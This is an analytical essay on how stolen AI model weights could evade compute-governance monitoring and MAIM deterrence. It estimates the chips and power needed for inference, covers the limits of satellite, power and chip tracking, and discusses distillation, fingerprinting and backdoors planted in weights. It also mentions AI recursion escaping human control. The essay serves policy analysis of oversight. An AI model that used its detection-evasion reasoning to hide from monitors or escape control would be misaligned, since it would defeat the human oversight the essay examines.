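# Stolen model weights and the schemes that watch AI training runs

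## Why governance watches training runs, and what theft changes

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing hardware on which AI systems run. Most of its measures focus on the training run, the long and expensive computation that produces an advanced model. Some laws require developers to report runs above a certain size. Other rules, many of them still proposals, would have cloud companies identify customers who rent enough chips for a large run, have treaty inspectors verify that nobody is conducting a forbidden one, or build reporting and limiting functions into the chips. Under a 2025 deterrence proposal, states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, which also requires them to detect the bid before it succeeds.

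A state could also steal a finished model. It would gain the model's capabilities without conducting the training run, so anyone watching its territory for large runs would have nothing to detect. How much this matters depends on the scheme and on what the thief has to do next.

### What a finished model is

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers. The developer's chips process an enormous amount of data, compare the network's predictions with the data, and adjust the weights a little each time to improve the predictions. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, adjusting the weights further to make it more useful, which takes far less computation. Running the finished model to produce an output from an input is called inference.

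The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP (from "floating-point operations"). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It also discusses a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which an American executive order introduced in October 2023 and which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of that time, performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 30% of its peak speed, the rate the paper assumes. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes some 94 million chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the size of one that Amazon's cloud division had announced, would need about six and a half months and would draw more than 25 megawatts throughout. By contrast, a single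 copy of a trained model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips.

Companies use more compute in total to run models than to train them, because popular services answer millions of people. A thief doesn't need to serve that many people, so they can use less compute.

A training run produces a model's weights, stored in one or more files. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary commercial drive. Anyone who copies the weights and the software needed to run them has the model, and the owner still has it too.

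### The case for watching chips

According to Sastry and colleagues, developing AI takes data, algorithms (the code that fixes the network's structure and the training procedure), compute, and people who know how to combine them. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with a copy can pass them on. People are hard to measure and, in a free society, hard to restrict. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make chips practical to control.

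The first is detectability. A large training cluster contains tens of thousands of chips joined by fast links. The building that houses it may cover several football fields, draw as much power as tens of thousands of American households and cost billions of dollars. Its owner needs permits and an allocation of electricity. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the largest class existed in 2023. Some could be hidden underground or inside other industrial plants, though this adds to the cost.

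Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them. A developer must own or rent chips, and a chip one party is using is unavailable to others. Even a hacker who gets into a cluster loses access once the owner notices. Access to information can't be cut off this way once it gets out, as the American government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

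Quantifiability is the simplest of the four. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed and memory, so they can work out the largest training run a site could complete in a given time. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. When the paper was written, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A government with influence over a few firms can therefore affect everyone's supply.

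Watching chips would be of little use if capable models did not need many of them. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute in notable training runs had doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, and that developers kept paying for larger runs because they reliably gave better models. As long as that holds, an authority that can see the large clusters can tell where the most capable models might come from, though not yet which models they are. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it, and that the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines.

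### What the argument concedes about existing models

The same paper rates the trained model on the same scale as the ingredients used to make it. Three columns of that comparison are relevant to theft.

| Property | Compute | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Medium | High |

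The one "High" for a trained model presumably reflects how few organisations can produce a frontier model. That concentration lasts only while those organisations keep their model weights to themselves. A single theft puts a model in someone else's hands, even though the number of organisations able to produce one stays the same.

Sastry and colleagues write that attackers could steal even models whose weights are unpublished, such as GPT-4, by hacking or through an insider, and then deploy them. The attackers may be states, which are hard to monitor and have less to fear from legal penalties. Individual copies need so little compute that it is extremely difficult to find the computers running them, and engineers can often compress a model to run on less powerful hardware. The owner's safeguards may not survive the theft either. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers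 spent $200 and used one graphics chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. A thief with the weights of a secret model could do the same, though it would cost more for a larger model.

The paper offers this concession as a reason to regulate development. Since nobody can police every copy of a model, regulators should act before the model exists. This is good reasoning when applied to the developer, because a regulator who knows of a training run in advance can insist on tests and security before there is anything to steal. But the difficulty of policing copies becomes a problem once a model is stolen. The thief has a model that was already developed in another country's data centre, under another country's law. Only deployment remains, and the paper judges that stage too hard to watch. It makes one important reservation, which is that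 running a model on a large scale still takes many chips, and compute governance can help to show who has the most capacity for inference.

An appendix to their paper compares training to uranium enrichment, since both are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. By that analogy, a stolen model is like enriched uranium taken from someone else's plant. But a model thief is better off than a uranium thief, because the owner still has the model, so an inventory reveals no loss, and the thief can make as many copies as it likes.

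### Weights, methods and outputs

Talk of "stealing AI" runs together three different acts, and they spare the thief different amounts of work.

A thief who takes a model's weights doesn't have to train the model, because the owner has already paid for the chip-hours, collected the data, and made the mistakes. The thief may want to fine-tune the model to change its language or remove its refusals, but this costs far less than the training run, and the model works without it.

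A thief who steals an algorithmic insight, meaning knowledge of a training method that yields the same capability with less compute, still has to train a model. But the thief can skip the experiments the owner ran to find the method, and the training run can be smaller. The gain can be large. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, greatly increased what developers could get from a given amount of data and compute, yet according to Sastry and colleagues its inventors used roughly the amounts already available. An authority watching for large runs might still detect the thief's run, unless the method has shrunk it below the size the authority is looking for.

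Outputs are the third target. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and a competitor can do it by posing as an ordinary customer, without breaking into anything. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and an interested party, as saying that competitors can acquire capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. The competitor avoids much of the work of producing good training data and finding out how to create a capability, but it still needs its own model to train and chips to train it on. Distillation has received most of the political attention, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities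 extracted from American models.

Only the theft of weights, then, does away with the run altogether. Even so, it leaves the thief short of several things.

A thief most obviously needs chips, and how many depends on what it wants to do with the model. A few dozen may be enough to run one copy, but serving thousands of users, or running a very large number of copies on a research problem, takes thousands of chips in a specialised data centre. The thief may already own such a data centre, built for other purposes.

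The thief also lacks the staff who built the model. They know which approaches failed, why the training data has the mix it does, and what to try when the model misbehaves, and little of this can be learned from the weights. It is hard to say how much this matters, because Sastry and colleagues find expertise the hardest ingredient to quantify. Lacking those staff would probably only delay a state with good engineers of its own.

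A stolen model stays at roughly the level it had when the thief copied it, apart from what fine-tuning and better software can add, while the original developer goes on to train a successor. To keep up, the thief must steal again or train a new model of its own. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year, but the compute needed to reach the frontier rises, so training a model that keeps up would take a large run, which would make the thief visible again to the schemes that watch for them.

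### The public record

Few thefts of weights are publicly known, according to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters report by Alper on letters from Representative Ro Khanna. Khanna, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. On 30 September 2026 he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their defences. He argued that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one such theft, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to Reuters. Because Khanna was in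 the minority, his letters did not legally oblige the companies to answer.

Senators Grassley and Banks had tried something similar in April. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they sent nine questions to nine companies, with answers due by 20 May, including how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to weights. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) adds that the letters asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies for reporting security threats to the government.

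The closest thing to a public case of weight theft that autumn was at Fireworks AI, which hosts models for more than 10,000 customers and is not a frontier developer. It was breached twice in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group and lists "datasets and other AI-related data" among the losses from the second. Inc. Russia, citing a company statement of 9 November, reports that model weights were compromised. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the first intruders reached partially created models in some cases. It is unclear whose weights these were. Fireworks works largely with open-weight models, which anyone may download, so the weights seem more likely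 to be from customers' adapted versions than from a leading laboratory's secret model.

The criminals in this case were also fairly conspicuous. In the second breach, they ran their own workload on Fireworks' development machines, and the company detected suspicious activity that same day. Greig describes a wider pattern in which criminals hijack a firm's paid access to AI models, sometimes running up over $100,000 in charges in a day. Victims notice such bills and can revoke the access. If an intelligence service copied the model's weights and ran them on its own chips, the victim would see no charges and could not stop the use by revoking access.

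The short list of known cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because a theft becomes public only if someone detects it and the victim, or a government that has learned of it, chooses to disclose it. A state that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

Any scheme for restraining AI development has to account for the possibility of a theft that its enforcers don't know about. How well it would cope depends on what it lets an outside party observe, what a state with stolen weights could do unseen, and what would still be visible.

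## How visible the use of a stolen model would be

Training a model and running a stolen copy both use chips that draw power and give off heat, so an observer can look for either in the same way. They differ in how many chips they need. A rough calculation, with several assumed inputs, shows how large that difference is.

### The chips needed for training and for use

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing resources behind AI, lists the training of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, somewhat more than Sastry and colleagues assume for an H100, the run would take 347 million chip-hours. Finishing it in 100 days would require about 145,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the networking and cooling, they would draw about 200 megawatts.

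Epoch AI separately estimates that the same run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Over 100 days, that is about 102,500 chips and 130 megawatts, which implies a faster rate of 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip. At Sastry and colleagues' slower rate, the run would need about 193,000 chips to finish in the same time. These are all estimates, and Epoch's rest largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch says are often vague. But they all imply a site of well over 100 megawatts.

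Suppose the stolen model has a trillion weights and uses 50 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Developers often build large models this way to save compute. At one byte per weight, the model takes up a terabyte of chip memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so two standard servers of eight chips each can hold the model, with some room left for the text it is processing. Together, the servers draw about 22 kilowatts.

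Producing a token takes about two operations for each active weight, a multiplication and an addition, so about 10¹¹ operations in this case. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training because they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. If a chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it produces 1,000 tokens a second. Suppose the thief runs 30,000 agents, copies of the model that work through long tasks with little supervision, and each writes 50 tokens a second. Running them would take 1,500 chips and about 2 megawatts, roughly a hundredth of what the training run needed.

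The least certain input is the assumed speed of 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. This is about 5% of an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and the true rate depends on the software, how many requests the chips handle together and how much text each agent keeps in memory. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to process the text that the agents read. If the real requirement were five times higher, the 30,000 agents would need 7,500 chips and about 10 megawatts.

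The same assumptions give the following figures for other uses. The last two columns are for a model with ten times as many total and active weights. The national service has 100 million users, each receiving 10,000 tokens a day, and enough chips for twice the average load.

| Use | Chips | Power | Chips, larger model | Power, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons team, 200 agents | 16 | 22 kW | 160 | 220 kW |
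| Cyber unit, 1,000 agents | 50 | 70 kW | 500 | 700 kW |
| Research, 30,000 agents | 1,500 | 2 MW | 15,000 | 21 MW |
| National service | 23,000 | 32 MW | 230,000 | 320 MW |
| Research, a million agents | 50,000 | 70 MW | 500,000 | 700 MW |

A weapons team or a cyber unit needs only a small deployment, even with the larger model, because few people need its answers. A national service needs a large one. Automated research could need either, depending on how many agents the state wants and what they study. If they study AI, the state needs chips for their experiments as well as for running the agents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts research, training and inference as separate uses of a developer's compute, and the table covers only inference.

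### Finding a hidden data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection, using sites with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100s and counting about a kilowatt for each H100. A site with 10,000 usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small would be unusual. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

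Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. Their evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the detection rate doesn't measure how many ordinary factories the program would flag if someone ran it over a whole country.

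Researchers who track data centres usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or existing databases, and then look for it in satellite images, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The researchers can estimate the power of the computing equipment from the type and size of the cooling units. Where they had another figure for comparison, their estimates fell between 77% and 118% of it. In November 2026 they estimated that they covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. They expect to miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Some large buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design, for example, can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans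 outside.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is similarly cautious. It finds that satellite images work well for following construction but poorly for finding unknown sites or following operations after a site opens. Its best example of a discovery comes from xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, whose location was already known. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines there, although the permits covered 15.

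Electricity use offers an independent check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on its enforcement, notes that an H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, and that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to facilities that need as much power as a large data centre, such as aluminium smelters. Inspectors could then visit any site with an unusually high load. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful, because although a utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. A 1-megawatt load could belong to a large hospital or a cold store. A state can also generate its own power, and a rival government is unlikely to get the utility's records.

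*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because the chips give off so much heat. But a site that uses less power gives off less heat, and 2 megawatts is unremarkable in an industrial district. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up compressors and fans even underground, but someone has to place the sensors near a site that is already under suspicion. Intercepting communications helps little, because the distinctive traffic of a training cluster stays on its internal network, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, and a model that serves only an intelligence agency would not need to send anything outside.

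These limits matter more for a stolen model than for a hidden training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They worry that a state might spread one training run over 20 such sites, which is difficult because the sites have to keep exchanging data. A state using a stolen model would avoid this difficulty, because separate copies of a model can work without exchanging data. One site of that size could run the 30,000 agents three times over. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that the work chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that pace, the same agents would need half the power after a year and a half.

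Even large sites might go undetected if someone deliberately hid them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

A thief may not need to hide a building, however. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from an official ceremony in October 2023, when land clearing began, to August 2026. By then it had 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. Epoch's analysts could tell that a building was operating partly because streaks of colour in satellite images suggested that its cooling fans were turning. The fans would turn in the same way whichever model the chips were running. The 30,000 agents would take up less than 2% of the site, and even the national service would take up less than a third.

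### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so an authority could in principle count the chips there and track them to their owners. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also checking other suppliers' records, since data centres need many specialised components besides chips.

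Much of this counting can already be done from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could support almost seven simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's, or run the 30,000 agents more than 600 times over. The count would have to be far more exact to rule out a small site running a stolen model.

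Customs records can help to show where chips go, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database of chip imports that draws on them. Smugglers try to defeat such records. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and reports on AI risk, describes a smuggling network that replaced the Nvidia labels on advanced chips with those of an invented brand. The network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI in 2026 that fell just under the limits of the export rules, so a count of only the restricted chips would have missed them.

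Chip tracking has a more basic weakness against theft. If a state runs the stolen model on chips it already owns, the theft doesn't change its purchases. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, or something similar. Such a rule would cover rented chips but not those the state owns.

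A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, suggests combining data on server imports, building permits, electricity and water use, satellite images and job advertisements, which might reveal a pattern even if no single source is conclusive. This seems promising against a state that is building new facilities, but a cyber unit that takes over 50 chips in an existing data centre would leave almost none of these traces.

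### Human sources

An informant inside the project can report which model is running and where it came from, which satellite photographs of the building can't show. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI, and note that both have strong precedents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that whistleblowers could be useful even where developers split the work over fairly small clusters. This is an advantage over satellites, since even a small site can have an employee who is willing to report on it.

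But small projects also employ fewer people, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe, and so leave fewer traces of every kind. A large training run involves engineers, data specialists, construction workers and suppliers. To use a stolen model, a state needs the people who obtained it, a few who can get it running, and the users. An intelligence service can choose all of them from staff it has already vetted. Most of the users needn't know that the model is stolen, since they may receive it under a new name.

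The proposals for whistleblower protection and regular interviews also assume an agreement that gives inspectors some access to the people concerned. Without one, a government must rely on spies and defectors. It needs some luck to have a good source in the right office, and nobody outside the government can estimate how likely that is. Human sources are probably the best chance of discovering a small, secret use of a stolen model, but hearing nothing from them is only weak evidence that there is no such use.

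### The model's public behaviour

Detection is much easier if a state offers the stolen model to the public, because outsiders can test it and might notice a jump in capability that the country's known chips and earlier models don't explain.

A sudden jump in a Chinese model's performance would be harder to interpret. The best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours, whereas researchers estimate that the lag should be about 13 months based on computing power alone. 80,000 Hours attributes much of this difference to distillation, and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half of the gap. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. If a Chinese model suddenly caught up with the American frontier, the cause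 could be stolen weights, a very successful distillation campaign or a new training method.

The owner of the original model could also compare its outputs with those of a suspected copy. Because a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens, the owner would put the same questions to both models many times and compare how often each answer comes up. Identical copies running with the same settings will differ only by chance, while models with different weights will usually differ somewhere, even if most of their answers look alike. A developer can also prepare for theft by training its model to give a strange reply to a secret phrase, then trying the phrase on any model it later suspects.

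The thief can disturb this comparison without meaning to. Fine-tuning the model for another language changes its probabilities and may weaken the planted reply. Many public services also give the model hidden instructions or filter what it writes, so a customer doesn't see the raw output. The owner then has to decide whether two models that no longer give the same answers are related, which is harder than deciding whether they are identical.

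Distillation causes the opposite problem by making models resemble each other when nobody has stolen any weights. A distilled model may pick up the original's phrasing and mistakes, and even give the original's name when someone asks what it is. Similar answers to ordinary questions are therefore poor evidence of theft. The evidence would be stronger if the suspect model gave the planted reply, or matched the original on inputs that a distiller had no reason to collect, such as meaningless strings of characters. Comparing the weights directly would be better still, but the owner would need a copy of the suspect's files.

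All these tests also require someone who can query the model. Any of a national service's 100 million users could run the tests, or give their account to someone who can. If a weapons team keeps the model on its own network, outsiders can't query it. A cyber unit's victims may recover code that the model wrote, but they would have only a few samples, perhaps edited by human operators, and no way to ask the model for more.

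## Deterrence by mutual sabotage

A government that has no right to inspect a rival's data centres can still threaten to wreck them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence scheme based on that threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers.

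Their scheme rests on the claim that if one state alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, it could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could answer them. It might even find a way to neutralise their nuclear arsenals. The rivals could not count on its goodwill. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, remark that Russia would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends. Rivals would therefore sabotage the leading project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would have less reason to try for a monopoly. Fear of a monopoly may be enough to prompt sabotage even if the claim about its power is wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that national security officials may increasingly worry about a decisive advantage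 while it remains deeply uncertain whether one is technically possible.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, under which a state refrains from a nuclear attack because its victim would keep enough weapons to strike back. Under MAIM, a state would instead sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. A state can only sabotage a project it notices in time, so a project that begins with a stolen model is a serious test of the scheme.

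### The ladder and the red line

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks on a rival's project, which they call maiming attacks, as an escalation ladder. Intelligence agencies first spy on the project. They may then sabotage it covertly, for instance by tampering with a model during training so that it performs worse than its developers expected. The next steps are open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down. David Abecassis, writing in *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, adds that the attacker may not know whether a mild measure will work until it has tried one.

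The paper's main example of a red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human researchers. Hendrycks has described it as thousands of AIs doing this work, and expects that it would take months and that others could detect and sabotage it. He and Khoja distinguish it from people using AI to help with their research, as they do now. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any state will get far enough ahead to dominate, since China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn those months into an enormous difference in capability.

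States would at first rely on spies to see a recursion coming. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is workable because security at most AI laboratories is very lax, and because frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Later, states would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and AI systems might eventually help inspectors tell a destabilising project from a data centre that only serves consumers.

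Poor security therefore helps the scheme, because rivals can monitor a laboratory that their spies can enter, but it also lets them copy the model.

### Whether theft can serve as sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider it implausible that a company could keep its weights from a superpower determined to have them. The covert sabotage they describe damages a project, either through insiders who tamper with the weights, the training data or the chip factories, or through hackers who degrade the training. A theft leaves the project intact but could still serve the purpose of deterrence. On that view, a Chinese theft of an American model, or the reverse, would be one of the milder ways of enforcing deterrence rather than a breakdown of it.

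A defender of MAIM argued in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its own AI and its rival's, whatever level the two have reached. Stealing the weights narrows that gap, so theft is arguably a maiming attack. Wildeford and Delaney, who are on the other side of the debate, similarly think that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, and that theft might keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. They see this as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination.

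A formal model helps to show why the gap matters so much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, let V be the value of winning, π the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage if it doesn't and the enemy retaliates, and I a fixed cost of acting. The attacker breaks even when

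πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the threshold is V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with an even chance of success is the better choice only when victory is worth more than 102. If the chance of success, π, is one in ten, victory has to be worth more than 910. Nuclear powers keep π low by hiding or protecting their missiles, which makes waiting the better choice. According to the paper, there is no equivalent protection in a race to AGI. Whoever comes second is completely dominated and cannot retaliate, so its payoff is about zero.

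Theft would raise the payoff for coming second. A state that can copy the winner's model has less reason to start a war to avoid losing. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to saying this when they write that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants better security at AI companies, because if the possibility of theft keeps some states calm, a company that made its weights impossible to steal might alarm them.

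The argument that theft preserves parity is serious but has several weaknesses. Covert sabotage reduces the amount of dangerous AI in the world, whereas theft gives a second state a model that only one held before. MAIM is supposed to discourage reckless projects as well as monopolies, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a recursion could escape human control, which would threaten even the allies of the state that attempted it. Theft does not stop the first state's recursion, and it gives a second state the means to attempt its own.

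The parity may also be brief. If the original developer began a recursion that made research ten times as fast, a three-month-old stolen copy would soon be as far behind as a copy two and a half years old would be at the ordinary pace. The thief would have to keep stealing until the lead became decisive, or start a recursion of its own. Theft is therefore most reassuring when AI is advancing at its usual speed, which is also when the fear of monopoly is least urgent.

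A stolen model also would not put a country like Russia on equal terms with the United States. Russia would have the American model but only a small fraction of the chips needed to use it as the Americans could. That might be enough for cyber operations or weapons research, but Russia would lose a contest between two automated research programmes. It is unclear whether such a partial remedy would reassure a Russian government enough to stop it considering war, and Hendrycks and Khoja offer no evidence either way.

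Theft is also a poor signal. States use an escalation ladder to warn a rival that it is going too far, but a successful intelligence service will hide the theft of the rival's weights. If the victim does find out, it has to guess the motive, because a state that wanted only to keep up would have taken the same files as one that wanted to overtake.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that firms declare they have put backdoors in their model weights, which would make stolen copies less useful. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A thief who believed the firm had planted backdoors would have to search for them, and could never be sure that an apparently clean model was safe to trust with military work. This might discourage theft at almost no cost to the firm, and the declaration could even be a bluff. But a copy that the thief doesn't trust does less to restore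 parity, so the more effective the backdoors are, the less theft can reassure an anxious rival.

### A recursion that starts from a copy

More worryingly, the thief could use the model to cross the red line by starting a recursion, in which AI does AI research by itself. A state that first had to train a model capable of this would give its rivals months to notice and interfere. A thief skips that training, so its rivals could begin looking for the recursion only once it was under way.

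The red line itself makes this easier. It prohibits a way of using a model, so a state may own a model capable of autonomous research as long as human researchers stay in charge. Suppose MAIM leads an American company to keep its researchers in charge, and a foreign intelligence service then copies the model. The company's restraint does not bind the thief, who has only to carry out the forbidden use because the company has already done all the visible work of producing the model.

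How visible that part would be depends on what the recursion consists of. Thousands of agents could fit into one corner of an existing data centre. On the assumptions used earlier for a model with a trillion weights, 5,000 research agents would need some 250 chips and 350 kilowatts. A model ten times larger would need ten times as much. Both power draws are well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

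But the agents would also have to train models to test their research ideas, and without enough chips they would produce ideas faster than they could test them. Building a much stronger successor would probably also require a training run at something like full scale. A thief's recursion would therefore tend to grow until it needed the large data centres it had avoided at first. It might stay small if the agents found a far more efficient training method, which would be one of their goals.

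Even then, an observer might see nothing new, because a state with a large AI industry could move the experiments into a big data centre it already has. Hendrycks's claim that a recursion would be discernible seems plausible for a project at a well-known American company with lax security and talkative employees, but much less plausible for a secret programme staffed by an intelligence service.

Abecassis thinks a recursion might run its course in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. Their reply is more convincing for an ordinary developer than for a thief, because rivals can use that time only once they know the recursion has begun. If a recursion takes eight months and rivals need seven to detect it, they have one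 month to decide on an attack and carry it out.

They would then have to choose a target whose loss would set the thief back. A developer whose unfinished run is sabotaged may lose months of training, although Abecassis points out that it can go back to the last good version it saved. A thief already has a finished model and can store copies in a dozen places, so the weights would survive even if every data centre were destroyed.

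But weights are useless for research without chips to run them on, and chips are much harder to replace. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. This would hurt a thief as much as an honest developer, perhaps more if the thief depended on imports or smuggling. So surviving copies of the weights do not by themselves defeat MAIM, because sabotage could still cripple a recursion by taking away its hardware, provided the saboteur knew which hardware to attack. Otherwise, the saboteur would have to attack the country's AI data centres generally, including the ones that run hospitals' software and people's chatbots. To order that, a government would need much stronger evidence and a willingness to take much greater risks.

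### Abecassis's conditions

To judge MAIM, Abecassis draws on the literature on deterrence, especially Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, for a list of seven conditions. In shortened form, they are:

1. The other side can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
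5. So is its will.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the other side could gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

He thinks MAIM's worst failing is that it lacks a red line that is clear, effective and possible to monitor. AI progress is gradual, so a state can approach a recursion in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Progress is also general, so a model that a company trained to write software will probably be better at AI research too. And an acceptable use may be very close to a decisive one.

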